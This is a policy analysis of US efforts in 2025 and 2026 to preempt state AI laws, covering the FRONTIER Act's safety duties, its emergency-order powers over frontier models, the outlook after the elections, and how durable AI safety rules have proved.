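In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House passed it, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By that November Republicans were circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The White House also failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) by Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and a sponsor of the main federal bill on frontier models.

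President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC is largely right about the president, because an executive order cannot by itself override a valid state statute. A court would have to accept the commission's theory. But the government can still make a state law expensive to keep, through lawsuits and lost grants. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating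 AI six months after the president warned them not to.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because only three states have laws on frontier models and two of them largely copied California's. Trahan adds that many of the world's leading AI companies have stayed in California under SB 53.

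### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have set federal requirements for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and created a system of independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

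Seven weeks later, the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This preemption has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets.

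Read literally, the clause might still let states take the stronger step of banning the release of models with an unreasonable risk, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state could not require a developer to get outside approval before a release, because the text treats such approvals as auditing. Developers would respond that another passage protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules impose no duties on developers concerning release, and a court would have to decide whether a ban is allowed.

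The bill would also replace most of what it removed. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as they must under SB 53, and to commission a yearly audit, as in Illinois. Several terms are stricter than California's:

- The top penalty is $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and a court can order compliance.
- A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. This would catch some well-funded laboratories that SB 53 treats as small because their annual revenue is below $500 million.
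- The largest developers must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Preemption of this kind is very different from the 2025 moratorium, which offered no comparable federal duties in place of the state ones.

The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered hosted access for six months and then decided to publish the weights would have to issue a new report with the results of that assessment. This suits open weights better than the White House review, which leaves unclear how to treat a model that starts closed. However, the developer could publish the report at the same moment as the weights, and nothing in this part of the bill would forbid releasing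 the weights after a bad result.

The bill would also be easy to weaken, because a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. Officials could therefore steadily reduce the number of models the Act covered, even if Congress kept it in force for decades. The official must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the computing threshold, since they let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

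### How an emergency order would work

The strongest part of the FRONTIER Act is a power to stop the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials might use it, for example, if they learned that a developer was about to publish weights that could help a novice make a pathogen.

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
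2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order by making a written finding with reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but needs a new finding each time.

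So the government could hold the weights back for up to $45 + 90 = 135$ days before the first renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies would find these penalties much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's.

The restraint's weakness is that it ends by default. If a distracted or unsympathetic Secretary did nothing on day 135, the developer could lawfully publish the weights on day 136, unless another rule forbade it. A fixed statutory ban would stay in force until somebody acted to end it. The short deadlines protect developers from open-ended orders based on weak evidence, a reasonable concern after June 2026. For weights, though, a better compromise might be an order that stayed in force until the Secretary explained in writing why the danger had passed.

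Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the June directive would have failed the test for catastrophic risk, because a few minor software flaws fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the limit would cover only restrictions based on that risk, so an official who gave another national security reason could argue that it did not apply.

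### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast reports that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. Trahan says the new version would also let the government order corrections or pause a model whenever a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. If the final wording matches that description, officials could act before a catastrophe was imminent.

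If federal law set only a floor, it could no longer preempt stricter state laws, and a state could revive New York's original ban. Companies would not get the single set of rules they wanted, and someone would have to decide which of two different rules is "more protective".

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Three-year block on laws about AI development | A discussion draft, which its sponsors followed with the FRONTIER Act |
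| FRONTIER Act, July text | No state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | No floor vote; expires with this Congress in January |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger state laws survive | Outline published, full text awaited |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill in the Senate | Not settled | A long way from a deal in October |
| Anthropic's proposal | Overrides some state laws | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite that part |

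The Senate bill comes from John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats feared Republicans would push the bill they wanted through Congress before January. The short time left makes this difficult. By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

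Anthropic had been circulating its proposal privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary issue an order before the courts review it. This difference matters for model weights because a developer could publish them while the government was still preparing its case. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

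Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the July text in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. The morning after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would be 11 and 29 short. President Trump can therefore probably block a bill, though Hashim thinks the election result makes Trump more likely to sign one. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that Democrats may also disagree among themselves, because candidates with very different views won.

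Once passed, a federal ban on dangerous releases would be hard to repeal, because a later majority would normally need 60 senators and a willing president. But a president who disliked the ban could appoint officials who wouldn't enforce it, and the Senate can confirm them by a simple majority.

### How long the rules have lasted so far

| Rule | Starting point | First clear weakening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
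| Anthropic's policy | In force September 2023 | Wider exception to the pause, October 2024 | 13 months |
| OpenAI's framework | Published December 2023 | Competitor clause, April 2025 | 16 months |
| US export rule on weights | Issued January 2025 | Dropped, May 2025 | 4 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Ban removed, March 2026 | 3 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applied from August 2025 | None | 16 months so far |
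| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | None | 11 months so far |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | None | 5 months so far |

At first sight, the laws that have taken effect look sturdier than the company policies. But SB 53 is still younger than Anthropic's policy was when the company first widened its exception. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that a rule weakens at random, on average once every 13 months. The chance that it goes $t$ months without weakening is

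$$e^{-t/13}$$

If the laws were no more durable than Anthropic's policy, the chance of a clean record would be about 43% for SB 53 ($t = 11$) and about 29% for Article 55 ($t = 16$), so neither record would be surprising. One company's history is a poor basis for estimating the rate, but a more careful estimate would also rest on too little data.

The laws that have survived also leave more decisions to the developer than those that have not. Under SB 53, a company can amend its own framework, so nobody has had to weaken the law to release a model. Article 55 lets the developer make the first judgement about acceptable risk. New York's original law and the export rule were more specific about what a developer could not do with a model, and both were gone within four months.

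States may now be moving toward stronger AI laws. California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with the leading laboratories, and New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, according to Trahan. Legislators who can easily strengthen a law can also weaken it, but in late 2026 most of the pressure on them was for stricter rules.
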